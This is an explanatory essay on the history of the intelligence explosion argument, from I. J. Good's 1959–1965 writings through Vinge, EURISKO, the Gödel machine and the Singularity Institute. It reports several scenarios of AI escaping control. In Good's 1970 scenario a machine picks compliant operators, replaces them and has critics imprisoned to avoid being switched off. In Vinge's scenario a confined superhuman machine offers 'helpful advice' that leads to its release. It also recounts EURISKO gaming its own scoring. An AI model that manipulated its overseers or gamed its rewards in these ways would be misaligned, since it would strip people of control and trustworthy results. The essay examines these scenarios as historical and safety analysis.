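# The intelligence explosion argument: its history, and why many AI researchers have not met it

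## What does the intelligence explosion argument say?

The intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, so that machines' abilities rise very quickly. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the idea its best-known wording in a 1965 essay. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have examined that reasoning ever since. The argument has recently become a practical matter too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems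 now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for the loop, in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, which then does the same. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly enough to include loops in which people still do almost all the work and loops whose gains soon run out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun in a small way, and an intelligence explosion is only one possible result.

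### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People build a machine at least as good as they are at designing such machines.
2. That machine designs a better one, which designs a better one again.
3. The gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next.
4. No outside limit stops the loop.
5. So capability rises very quickly, and goes far beyond the human level.

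Good's 1965 essay states the first premise and about half of the second. It only implies the repetition, as Ord notes, and uses the word "unquestionably" in place of the rest of the second premise.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why a machine could design something better than itself. Suppose people design a machine that is a better designer than they are. It can then design a machine better than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the new one must be better than the first. If the first machine only equals its makers, the argument also assumes that the method used to build it can be improved to produce a more intelligent machine. Chalmers thinks this is likely for most methods, because programmers can improve almost any program. Copying a human brain in software may be an exception, because making the copy more accurate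 would not make it more intelligent.

The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers's version, the "proportionality thesis", holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the one before, fifty generations multiply capability more than a hundredfold. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated the same point with a pile of uranium, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If the number is below one, the reaction dies away, and Yudkowsky called the counterpart in AI an "intelligence fizzle". If it is slightly above one, the reaction grows steadily, and if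 it is well above one, the pile explodes.

The argument also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which the premises leave mostly implicit. Fifty rounds end in the same place whether each takes a week or a decade, but only the weekly rounds would look like an explosion. Chalmers expects short rounds because machines above the human level would run on hardware much faster than brains. In an old calculation that he repeats, machines redesign their own processors. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now work twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the infinite series finishes within four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real rounds could shrink towards nothing, since training a new model or making a new chip takes some minimum time. That minimum rules out infinite growth in a finite time but still allows growth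 faster than exponential, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite growth anyway. The fourth premise therefore has to hold only for a while, and the conclusion still stands if growth levels off many orders of magnitude above where it began.

### Where the familiar doubts fall

Most objections deny one of these steps and leave the others alone, so two sceptics may have very little in common.

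The oldest doubts concern the first step, that people can build such a machine at all. Chalmers cites John Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine can match a human mind, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who argued that no computer can emulate human thought. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good considered that machines might hit a ceiling and turn out to be merely "fantastically useful" for looking things up, though he thought this unlikely. A narrower, current doubt is that AI may take over most of AI research and still fail at some part of it, such as judging which ideas deserve an experiment. Even a small remainder would limit the speedup. If machines do nine-tenths of the work instantly and people do the last tenth at their old pace, the whole job goes only ten times faster. John Searle's objection that a machine could behave intelligently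 without understanding anything does not challenge the first step, because the argument depends only on what the machine can do.

Someone can grant the first step and still deny that the machine would design a better one. One possible reason is that humans are already near the limit of possible intelligence, though Chalmers finds this implausible. Another is that intelligence and skill at designing machines may be different talents. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) observes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. A third reason is that the machine may be able to design a better one but unwilling to. Good worried that a selfish machine would not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger.

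The most developed objections target the third step, that the gains do not shrink too fast. Thorstad mainly argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up its easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept chips improving on schedule only by spending vastly more. Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and similar measures. These figures are a serious difficulty for the argument, but they don't settle the question alone, because an AI loop would also supply more and better researchers. The outcome depends on whether research capacity grows faster than ideas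 get harder to find, a balance that economists now express as a single number, r.

Limits on energy, chips and data bear on the fourth step, as do wars, accidents and laws. Chalmers thought that a lack of will, or a deliberate decision to stop, was most likely to prevent an explosion. Whether a limit counts as *outside* depends on how much of the process the loop includes. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes a loop that improves only software, one that also improves chip technology, and one that also builds the chip factories. Better algorithms, data and code alone would drive a software intelligence explosion, so a shortage of chips is an outside limit on it. If the loop includes the factories, the machines can work on the shortage themselves, although building factories is slow.

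Chan and colleagues point out that training a frontier model can take three months or more. Someone could therefore accept all four premises but doubt the conclusion, and expect a gradual rise.

Another objection, which applies to every step, is that "intelligence" is not a single thing that one system can have more of than another. Chalmers responds by replacing "intelligence" with any ability that can be used to create systems with more of that ability. Programming is a candidate, because better programmers may be able to write programs that program better still. If so, the argument works for programming, but whether skill in science, persuasion or war would rise with it is a separate, open question.

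### Fast, far and dangerous

People who discuss the intelligence explosion often treat three claims as one: that progress would be fast, that it would go far beyond human ability, and that it would be dangerous. Someone can hold any one of these without the others. An AI system might find ten years' worth of efficiency improvements in a summer and then find no more, in which case progress would be fast but would not go far. Human engineers might also build machines far more capable than themselves over three centuries, without an intelligence explosion.

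*Superintelligence* means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Chalmers requires it to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers usually describe it by its length. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasted months or years. A takeoff need not involve the loop, since people could in principle make the improvements themselves. Good's own description of the explosion varied. In a note to his 1962 essay, he used "explosive" to mean only "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", without specifying how far the process would go. In his 1965 essay, he wrote that machines would leave humans far behind, but he gave no speed.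 *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers's later response to critics, defines the explosion by both speed and extent, as a rapid increase that reaches superintelligence.

Concluding that the machines would be harmful requires further premises about their goals and the people who control them, which none of the five steps covers. Chalmers left open whether an explosion would be good or bad, and his list of possible results included both an end to disease and poverty and the end of the human race. Yudkowsky, who worried about the bad outcomes more than most, wrote that the result would depend strictly on the AI's goal system. Good wrote in his 1965 essay, as quoted on organism.earth, that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A person can also consistently reject the idea of an explosion and fear AI for other reasons, such as misuse by criminals or governments.

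People who worried about control had reason to take up the argument. Engineers usually keep control of a technology by releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong, and fixing the next one. Ord points out that large jumps between one model and the next would remove the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems, and that a single AI with the wrong goals could corrupt all its successors. A lead of a few months over a rival could also become decisive. How far the process goes matters too, because people find it hard to check the work of something much more capable than they are. None of these risks requires a hostile AI, and the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw the danger in indifference: an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources that people need to survive. The group also denied that it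 was predicting doom, since there would be no point in trying to intervene if the outcome were already fixed.

### Three definitions, sixty years apart

The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has changed over time. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave each interviewee a definition in which AI develops more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", until the process needs no human intervention. Chan and colleagues use the term to mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses advances that would otherwise take years "into months or less".

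| | Good, 1965 | Field and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A machine better than any human at every intellectual activity | AI that develops more advanced AI | AI that drives progress in AI |
| Part left for people | Not stated | None, past a certain point | Not stated |
| Speed | Not stated | Exponential growth | Years of progress in months or less |
| How far it goes | Far beyond human intelligence | Not stated | Not stated |

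Good's argument started from a machine that could beat people at everything, while the two recent definitions require only AI that is good at AI research. They also specify a speed of progress instead of an end point. Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to produce highly capable or superhuman systems, but they treat this as a consequence rather than part of the definition. With their definition, one could roughly check whether progress was fast enough by comparing a year's progress with the progress expected from earlier trends.

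The definition that Field and colleagues used is less clear. Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. But "faster and better than the last time" suggests rounds that get shorter as well as more productive, which would outpace any exponential. Most writers have meant this faster kind of growth. The condition about human intervention also matters. If people in a lab still chose every research goal and AI did the rest, so that five years of progress took six months, that would be an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition but not yet under the one used in the interviews, because the process would still need people. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything that will happen in that lab and give opposite answers when an interviewer asks whether they expect an explosion.

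### The singularity, accelerating technology and ordinary tools

The intelligence explosion is often confused with the *technological singularity*, a looser idea that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as essentially the arrival of superhuman minds, and Vinge is best known for the claim that nobody can predict what happens after that. An intelligence explosion is one way such minds could arrive. But "singularity" has other meanings too. Chalmers uses it for Good's loop itself, and mathematicians use it for a quantity that goes to infinity.

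Yudkowsky complained about this confusion on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), and separated the intelligence explosion from two other ideas that shared the label. One was Vinge's unpredictable future, and the other was accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Accelerating change is the idea that technological advances speed up further advances and progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict when machines will reach a given level. The three ideas support each other in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. If the future after superhuman AI is unpredictable, nobody can forecast it from a curve, and if machines take over the design of machines, progress should become faster than the old curve predicts.

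The claim that economic growth will accelerate is also a separate thesis. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which software copies of human brains do skilled work, and found that it would double in size every few months. Yudkowsky pointed out that nothing in that model is smarter than an existing human or designs a smarter successor.

Ordinary tools are a closer comparison, because they do help to build better tools. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers to design better chips, yet decades of this have not produced an explosion. Chan and colleagues think the difference is how much of the work the technology does. Engineers still make the important decisions about a new chip, so the pace of human work limits how fast chips improve. AI could take over a growing share of AI research until little or none was left for people. For Yudkowsky,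 the difference is whether the designer itself can be improved. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to build a larger or faster human brain, whereas an AI system could use its gains to make itself larger or faster.

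## Who first made the argument, and what became of it before 2000?

The fear that machines will displace people is older than the electronic computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler warned that people were creating their own successors, and urged them to destroy every machine. But Butler assumed that people would keep improving the machines themselves, and that the process would take ages. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) concluded that such ideas developed gradually as they passed from person to person. About ten years separated the first scientific hints of an intelligence explosion from Good's first version of the argument.

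### Von Neumann and Turing

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first electronic computers, came close to making the argument in the late 1940s. In a 1948 lecture on automata, or self-operating machines, he observed that a machine that makes other machines usually makes simpler ones. But above a certain level of complexity, he argued, a machine can copy itself or build something more complex. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, quoted by Muehlhauser, he added that above this level the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself.

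The lectures therefore contain a loop and the word "explosive", but von Neumann was discussing complexity, and a more complex machine is not necessarily a better designer. He did not say how fast the process would go, or compare the machines with people. Biological evolution would also fit his description. Von Neumann later spoke to a colleague, Stanislaw Ulam, about technology approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, who quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman minds.

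Alan Turing presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He thought that machines could learn from experience and sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", and people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Unlike von Neumann, Turing said how soon machines might overtake people and what it might lead to, but he did not suggest that they would design better machines.

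### Good's first versions

I. J. Good was Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War. The two discussed intelligent machines and automatic chess players there, according to James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book about AI risk. After the war, both men joined the University of Manchester, where their former section head, Max Newman, was planning a general-purpose computer.

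Good later traced the idea of an intelligence explosion to a short book review he published in 1951 in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*. The book was an introduction to calculating machines by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had left open whether machines would ever think for themselves. Good suggested that a machine would probably go from a person's intellectual inferior to their superior once it "could do its own programming", and that it might become "a modern oracle". He thus connected a machine's intelligence to its ability to improve machines, but he did not suggest that the improvement would repeat.

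The loop appears in a lecture Good gave at IBM's research laboratory in New York State in December 1958, while he was working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service. IBM issued it in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, and about which features of the brain engineers should copy. Near the end, Good supposed that someone had designed a machine that was "good enough", perhaps for $100 million. Its owners could use it to design a better one, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving human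 beings.

In the same lecture, Good said that a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was near a critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machine to having many excellent ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. This is an early example of someone choosing between lines of AI research partly for safety.

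Barrat links the idea to Good's study of neural networks, which fits the lecture, but dates that study to 1960 and the intelligence explosion to talks given in 1962. The IBM lecture shows that Good had already written about both in 1958. However, Good did not explain in the lecture how good a machine had to be to count as "good enough", or why such a machine could design a better one.

In his 1962 paper, Good described how engineers might reach the critical point. He thought the main difficulty might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Isaac Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that, work on the most pressing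 problems, such as those in medicine, would "make giant strides every month". Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

The 1962 paper appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that Good edited, and was published with two objections. In a note, Good considered the possibility that a very large brain, real or artificial, would be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can become too large, although he preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence. In a comment at the end of the paper, the associate editor wrote that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence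 would take a very long time to make progress on them. His example was psychical research. The general point is sound, and it anticipates the later objection that good ideas become harder to find.

### The 1965 essay

The best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which Good based on talks from 1962 and 1963. The famous passage is three sentences long, and the first defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at "all the intellectual activities". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine is by definition a better designer than any person. This fills the gap in the 1959 lecture, but it makes the starting point much harder to reach, since a machine that beat every human engineer at designing machines but could not write a decent novel would not qualify.

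In the second sentence, Good goes from saying that the machine could design better machines to saying that there "would then unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He does not explain why the machine would design them, or why the improvements would continue, beyond repeating his 1962 suggestion that a machine unwilling to design its own replacement could improve itself.

In the third sentence, Good says that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the passage often leave this condition out. The condition is odd because Good expected the builders to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to make it so. The passage offers no way to control a machine that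 is not cooperative.

Good gave one more supporting argument in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good wrote that this remark showed that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. He did not explain where that figure came from.

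The essay's main text runs to more than fifty pages, but Good discusses the explosion in only a few paragraphs near the beginning and one sentence of the conclusions. Most of the essay, including a twenty-page section on groups of brain cells, is a theory of how networks of neurons could store memories and meanings, which Good thought engineers would need to understand in order to build the machine. The explosion was his reason for thinking the machine would be worth its enormous cost. An economist had estimated John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", although he noted that "the sign is uncertain".

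Chalmers credits Good's 1965 essay with setting out the basic argument, while Muehlhauser dates the idea to Good's 1959 lecture. Both dates are reasonable. By 1959, Good had described a machine that designs a better machine and a sudden acceleration, and had warned about the machines' aims. No earlier scientific text in Muehlhauser's timeline has all three. In 1965, he added the name "intelligence explosion" and a definition of the machine which implies that it is a skilled designer. He never argued in any version for the third premise, that the gains would not shrink too fast. His account is the first full statement of the argument only in the sense that it connects an intelligent machine, the design of better machines and an explosive result.

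### Good's forecasts and his change of mind

Good repeatedly estimated when all this would happen, and Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, collected the dates.

| Year of text | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | In about 13 to 30 years, if within the next century |
| 1962 | A machine that could set off explosive progress in science | 1978 |
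| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before 2001 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | Around 1994, give or take ten years |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good pushed back his central date for the first ultraintelligent machine by sixteen years. All of his dates were too early, but he was better at guessing what kind of machine it would be. In 1965, he expected it to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly from rewards and punishments, and to be very good with language. That broadly describes today's leading AI systems, although he also thought the artificial neurons might communicate by miniature radio.

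In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good stressed both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. As Muehlhauser quotes him, Good thought the effects would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them, even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small. He hoped people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and safeguards by 1980.

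In the same paper, Good explained why being ready to switch the machine off might not be enough. The machine could recommend well-paid older men who were not worried about losing their jobs as its operators. It could then replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, later imprisoned. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians. In 1982, he suggested another approach to making a machine ethical. Philosophers were nowhere near agreement on ethics after 2,500 years, so he thought it might be best to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers.

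The call for an association had little effect. It appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, which few AI researchers are likely to have read. The computing historian Paul Ceruzzi (2022) remembers the paper as the first public discussion of Colossus, the secret wartime computer at Bletchley Park. Ceruzzi also notes that Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The film probably brought Good's ideas about intelligent machines to far more people than the journal did.

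Near the end of his life, Good became more pessimistic. In 1998, when he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society, he wrote a short biography of himself in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. His former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat. In it, Good recalled the opening of his 1965 essay, where he had written that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He now suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were behaving like lemmings.

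Barrat calls this a U-turn, but the change was smaller than that word suggests. The note is good evidence of it, since it gives Good's own words. Good had mentioned extermination as a possible result in 1959, and he never stopped expecting an explosion. By 1998, he no longer believed that people would be able to control what followed. His reason was the behaviour of rival countries, not anything new about the machines.

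### Solomonoff, Moravec and Vinge

The argument first took a mathematical form in 1985. Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, published *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a research community made up of people and of machines that could do the same work. Let C be the size of the community, and x the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Solomonoff assumed that x grows at a percentage rate proportional to C, because more researchers make faster progress. He also assumed that people spend a fixed sum, R, each year on new machine researchers. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum buys more of them. With A as a constant, the two assumptions are:

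- dx/dt = A · C · x
- dC/dt = R · x

Together, they imply that C eventually grows at a rate proportional to its own square. A quantity that grows at a rate proportional to its size grows exponentially and never becomes infinite, but with the square, it reaches infinity on a definite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". No real research community can become infinite, so the model must fail before then. More importantly, under the first equation a researcher always adds the same percentage improvement, however many discoveries others have already made. If ideas get harder to find, A should fall as x rises, and there may be no infinity point at all. Solomonoff had made Good's missing premise explicit, so people could examine it, but few did for another twenty years.

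Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a much wider audience with *Mind Children* in 1988. He based his forecasts mainly on the steadily falling price of computing power, and less on machines redesigning themselves. He accepted that intelligent machines would threaten human existence, because even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. But as Muehlhauser quotes him, Moravec thought people had very little choice, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would strike, and only a large and fast-growing culture could hope to survive such events indefinitely.

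Vinge did more than anyone else to revive Good's argument. In a short piece for the popular science magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity. A decade later, he developed the idea in a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. The paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine. Vinge thought Good had described the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and considered several routes to it, including computer networks, links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain.

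Vinge also rejected the idea of keeping a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to lead to freedom. Good had made a similar point about the power switch in 1970, but many more people read Vinge's version.

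Some of those readers met on the Extropian mailing list, which started in 1991. The Extropians wanted to use technology to extend human life and abilities. Muehlhauser reports that the list's members proposed important new ideas in hundreds of discussions, and that Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed these ideas in public. But the subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. An AI researcher in the mid-1990s could have read Vinge's paper, but would have had to join the list to follow its debate.

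### Programs that improve themselves

Meanwhile, a few AI researchers were trying to build programs that improved themselves. Good had described the basic idea in his 1959 lecture. He defined learning as changing a procedure in response to experience in a way that tends to improve it. In what he called learning of type II, the learner also improves its method of making those changes, and Good noted that there could be further levels.

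Douglas Lenat came to the same idea after AM, a program he wrote at Stanford University in the mid-1970s, ran out of discoveries. AM began with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and more than two hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. Starting from sets, it arrived at numbers, multiplication and prime numbers. Its progress then slowed, because rules that worked well for sets were much less helpful for numbers, and AM could not change its rules. Lenat therefore wrote EURISKO, which stored its rules of thumb in the same form as its other concepts, so that it could invent, test and revise them too.

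EURISKO's most famous success came in 1981, when Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of *Traveller*, a science fiction game with a long, complicated rulebook. The fleet had many slow, heavily armoured ships, a design human players had not thought of, and it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but Lenat and EURISKO won again. Lenat had guided the program throughout, checking its results and removing its bad ideas, and gave himself more than half of the credit. The program also found ways to cheat, such as a rule that earned a very high score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other valuable rules.

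EURISKO did not produce an intelligence explosion. Lenat and John Seely Brown partly explained why in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM represented each mathematical concept as a short program in the language Lisp, which suits mathematics so well that a small change to one of these programs often produced another meaningful concept. As the definitions became longer, small changes mostly produced nonsense. The gains shrank, as someone who doubts the third premise would expect. A single program from the early 1980s is weak evidence about the much more capable systems that Good had in mind, but for years it was the only practical test of the loop that anyone could cite.

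Lenat came to a different conclusion than Good did. He decided that programs could not learn much by themselves until they had a huge stock of everyday knowledge, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write that knowledge down by hand. He worked on it for the rest of his career.

Jürgen Schmidhuber pursued self-improvement more directly. His 1987 thesis at the Technical University of Munich described a program that evolves better programs, then evolves the methods it uses to do so, and the methods that improve those methods. In the 1990s, he designed neural networks that could alter their own connections. This work led in 2003 to the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. It makes a change only after proving that the change will serve its goal better than continuing to search.

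The proof guarantees that the machine never makes a change that is bad by its own standards, provided that its assumptions about the world are correct. Requiring a proof also makes the design very hard to use, because it is difficult to prove anything about the future behaviour of a complicated program, and some useful changes may have no proof. The Gödel machine has therefore been more important as a theoretical ideal than as a working program. Unlike Lenat, Schmidhuber expected machines to overtake people. He has often said that since his teens he has wanted to build a machine cleverer than himself and then retire. He mainly looked forward to the prospect, and did not turn it into a research programme on the dangers.

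### Why no research field followed

Good's association did not appear by 1980, and nothing much like it existed until the Singularity Institute opened in 2000, even though many AI researchers believed that machines could match people. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human within twenty years, and another 32% expected it in twenty to fifty years. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

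Leaders of the field also had every opportunity to read the argument. Minsky, Donald Michie and Oliver Selfridge, all important figures in early AI, were editorial consultants for *The Scientist Speculates*. Selfridge's piece, on automation and unemployment, comes straight after Good's paper in the book. This does not prove that any of them read Good's paper closely.

The weakness of the machines is a better explanation. In the lecture in which he predicted an explosion, Good also reported on the perceptron, which seemed able to tell whether a shape was on the left or the right and, according to "a rumour", could distinguish squares from circles. Rosenblatt had apparently withdrawn all his theorems about it. More than a decade later, Shakey, the best-known robot of its day, could barely get down a straight corridor. Someone who took Good's argument seriously in 1970 could have studied the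 question on paper, as Solomonoff did, but could not have tested the answer, because no machine could do even a small part of an engineer's job.

The AI winters, periods when funding and confidence collapsed, made matters worse. A critical report in 1966 led the American government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits, and money for neural network research, the approach Good had expected to succeed, almost disappeared. After a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the British government ended support for AI at all but two universities. Muehlhauser found that by about this time most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be and had begun to guard against exaggerated predictions. Older researchers warned younger ones not to repeat their mistakes.

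However, the winters cannot be the whole explanation. Good published his main papers between 1959 and 1970, when optimism about AI was at its height, and no field formed then either. Funding also returned in the 1980s. By 1986 a program that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, and nearly every large American company had its own AI group. But these companies wanted "expert systems" that were good at one narrow task. The winters affected what researchers were willing to work on, even after funding returned. Few people building a reliable program for a single task had a reason to ask what a machine better than people at everything would do.

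The argument's association with science fiction was a further difficulty. In 1965, Good complained that people made his point "so seldom outside of science fiction", and this hardly changed in the next two decades. Muehlhauser's timeline lists only seven works from 1966 to 1988, including two novels and two works by Good himself. Muehlhauser included only works that he thought had added a new idea, so there were certainly other discussions. Still, a researcher who raised the subject risked sounding like a novelist, in a field already worried about its reputation. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, wrote in 1976 that AI had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery".

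In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. It would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. The quotation described an intelligence explosion without using the term, and *Life* was one of the most widely read magazines in America. But Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, and other researchers accused Darrach of inventing quotations. Muehlhauser found plain errors in the article, such as calling Turing "Ronald". Many AI researchers must have first encountered the idea as an embarrassment to their profession.

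Novelists' hold on the subject may, however, have been as much a result of scientists' neglect as a cause of it. Scientists may have neglected the subject partly because of how Good presented it. He expected the machine to explain how to control it, and later suggested that it could settle ethics as well. On that view, most of the work could wait until the machine existed. He did not propose an experiment, a theorem to prove, or a smaller problem that a graduate student could have solved in three years. In 1965, he also guessed that no more than about a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, would be available for building an ultraintelligent machine, and that even this might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!"

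## How did AI safety writers develop the argument between 2000 and 2014?

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, at the age of twenty, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Good had proposed an association to discuss the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, but the institute's original aim was to build such a machine. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose stated on the institute's tax forms, which was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

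### From hastening the explosion to fearing it

Yudkowsky had been writing about the subject since he was seventeen. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay from November 1996, he made the calculation of ever-shorter doublings that Chalmers later repeated, and he expected a singularity by 2021. He eventually marked the essay obsolete. Between 1998 and 2000 he wrote several versions of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, on how to design a "seed AI", his term for a program that starts below the human level but understands its own design well enough to improve it. Unlike Lenat's EURISKO, which could revise its rules of thumb, a seed AI would be able to rewrite every part of itself.

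The idea weakens the first premise of Good's argument, because people would only have to build the seed, rather than a machine as good as they are at designing machines. Chalmers accepts that the loop could in principle start below the human level, but doubts that less intelligent systems could start it. The institute never found out whether they could. In 2001 it launched a programming language called Flare to help with the work, but cancelled the project two years later.

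At first Yudkowsky wanted the explosion to come as soon as possible. He assumed that a mind much more intelligent than people would also better understand what was right and act on it, so its makers would not need to give it good values. In a later blog post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he wrote that in his "reckless youth" he had thought it best to become as smart as possible as quickly as possible.

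According to Timelines, Eliezer Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. A machine that gets better at achieving its goals has no obvious reason to change them. One of his examples was a proposal to train an AI to value happiness by rewarding it for pictures of smiling people. A powerful enough AI might then fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces, because its makers had in fact taught it to value smiling faces.

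His views changed gradually, and he did not turn against building such a machine. In *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, he was already trying to work out how to give a self-improving AI safe goals. He still hoped for an explosion that started from a carefully designed AI, but he came to think that a careless project would probably cause a disaster. The institute's stated purpose changed more slowly. In 2007 the institute added the word "safe" and the aim of creating a research community, and from 2013 its purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", whoever built it.

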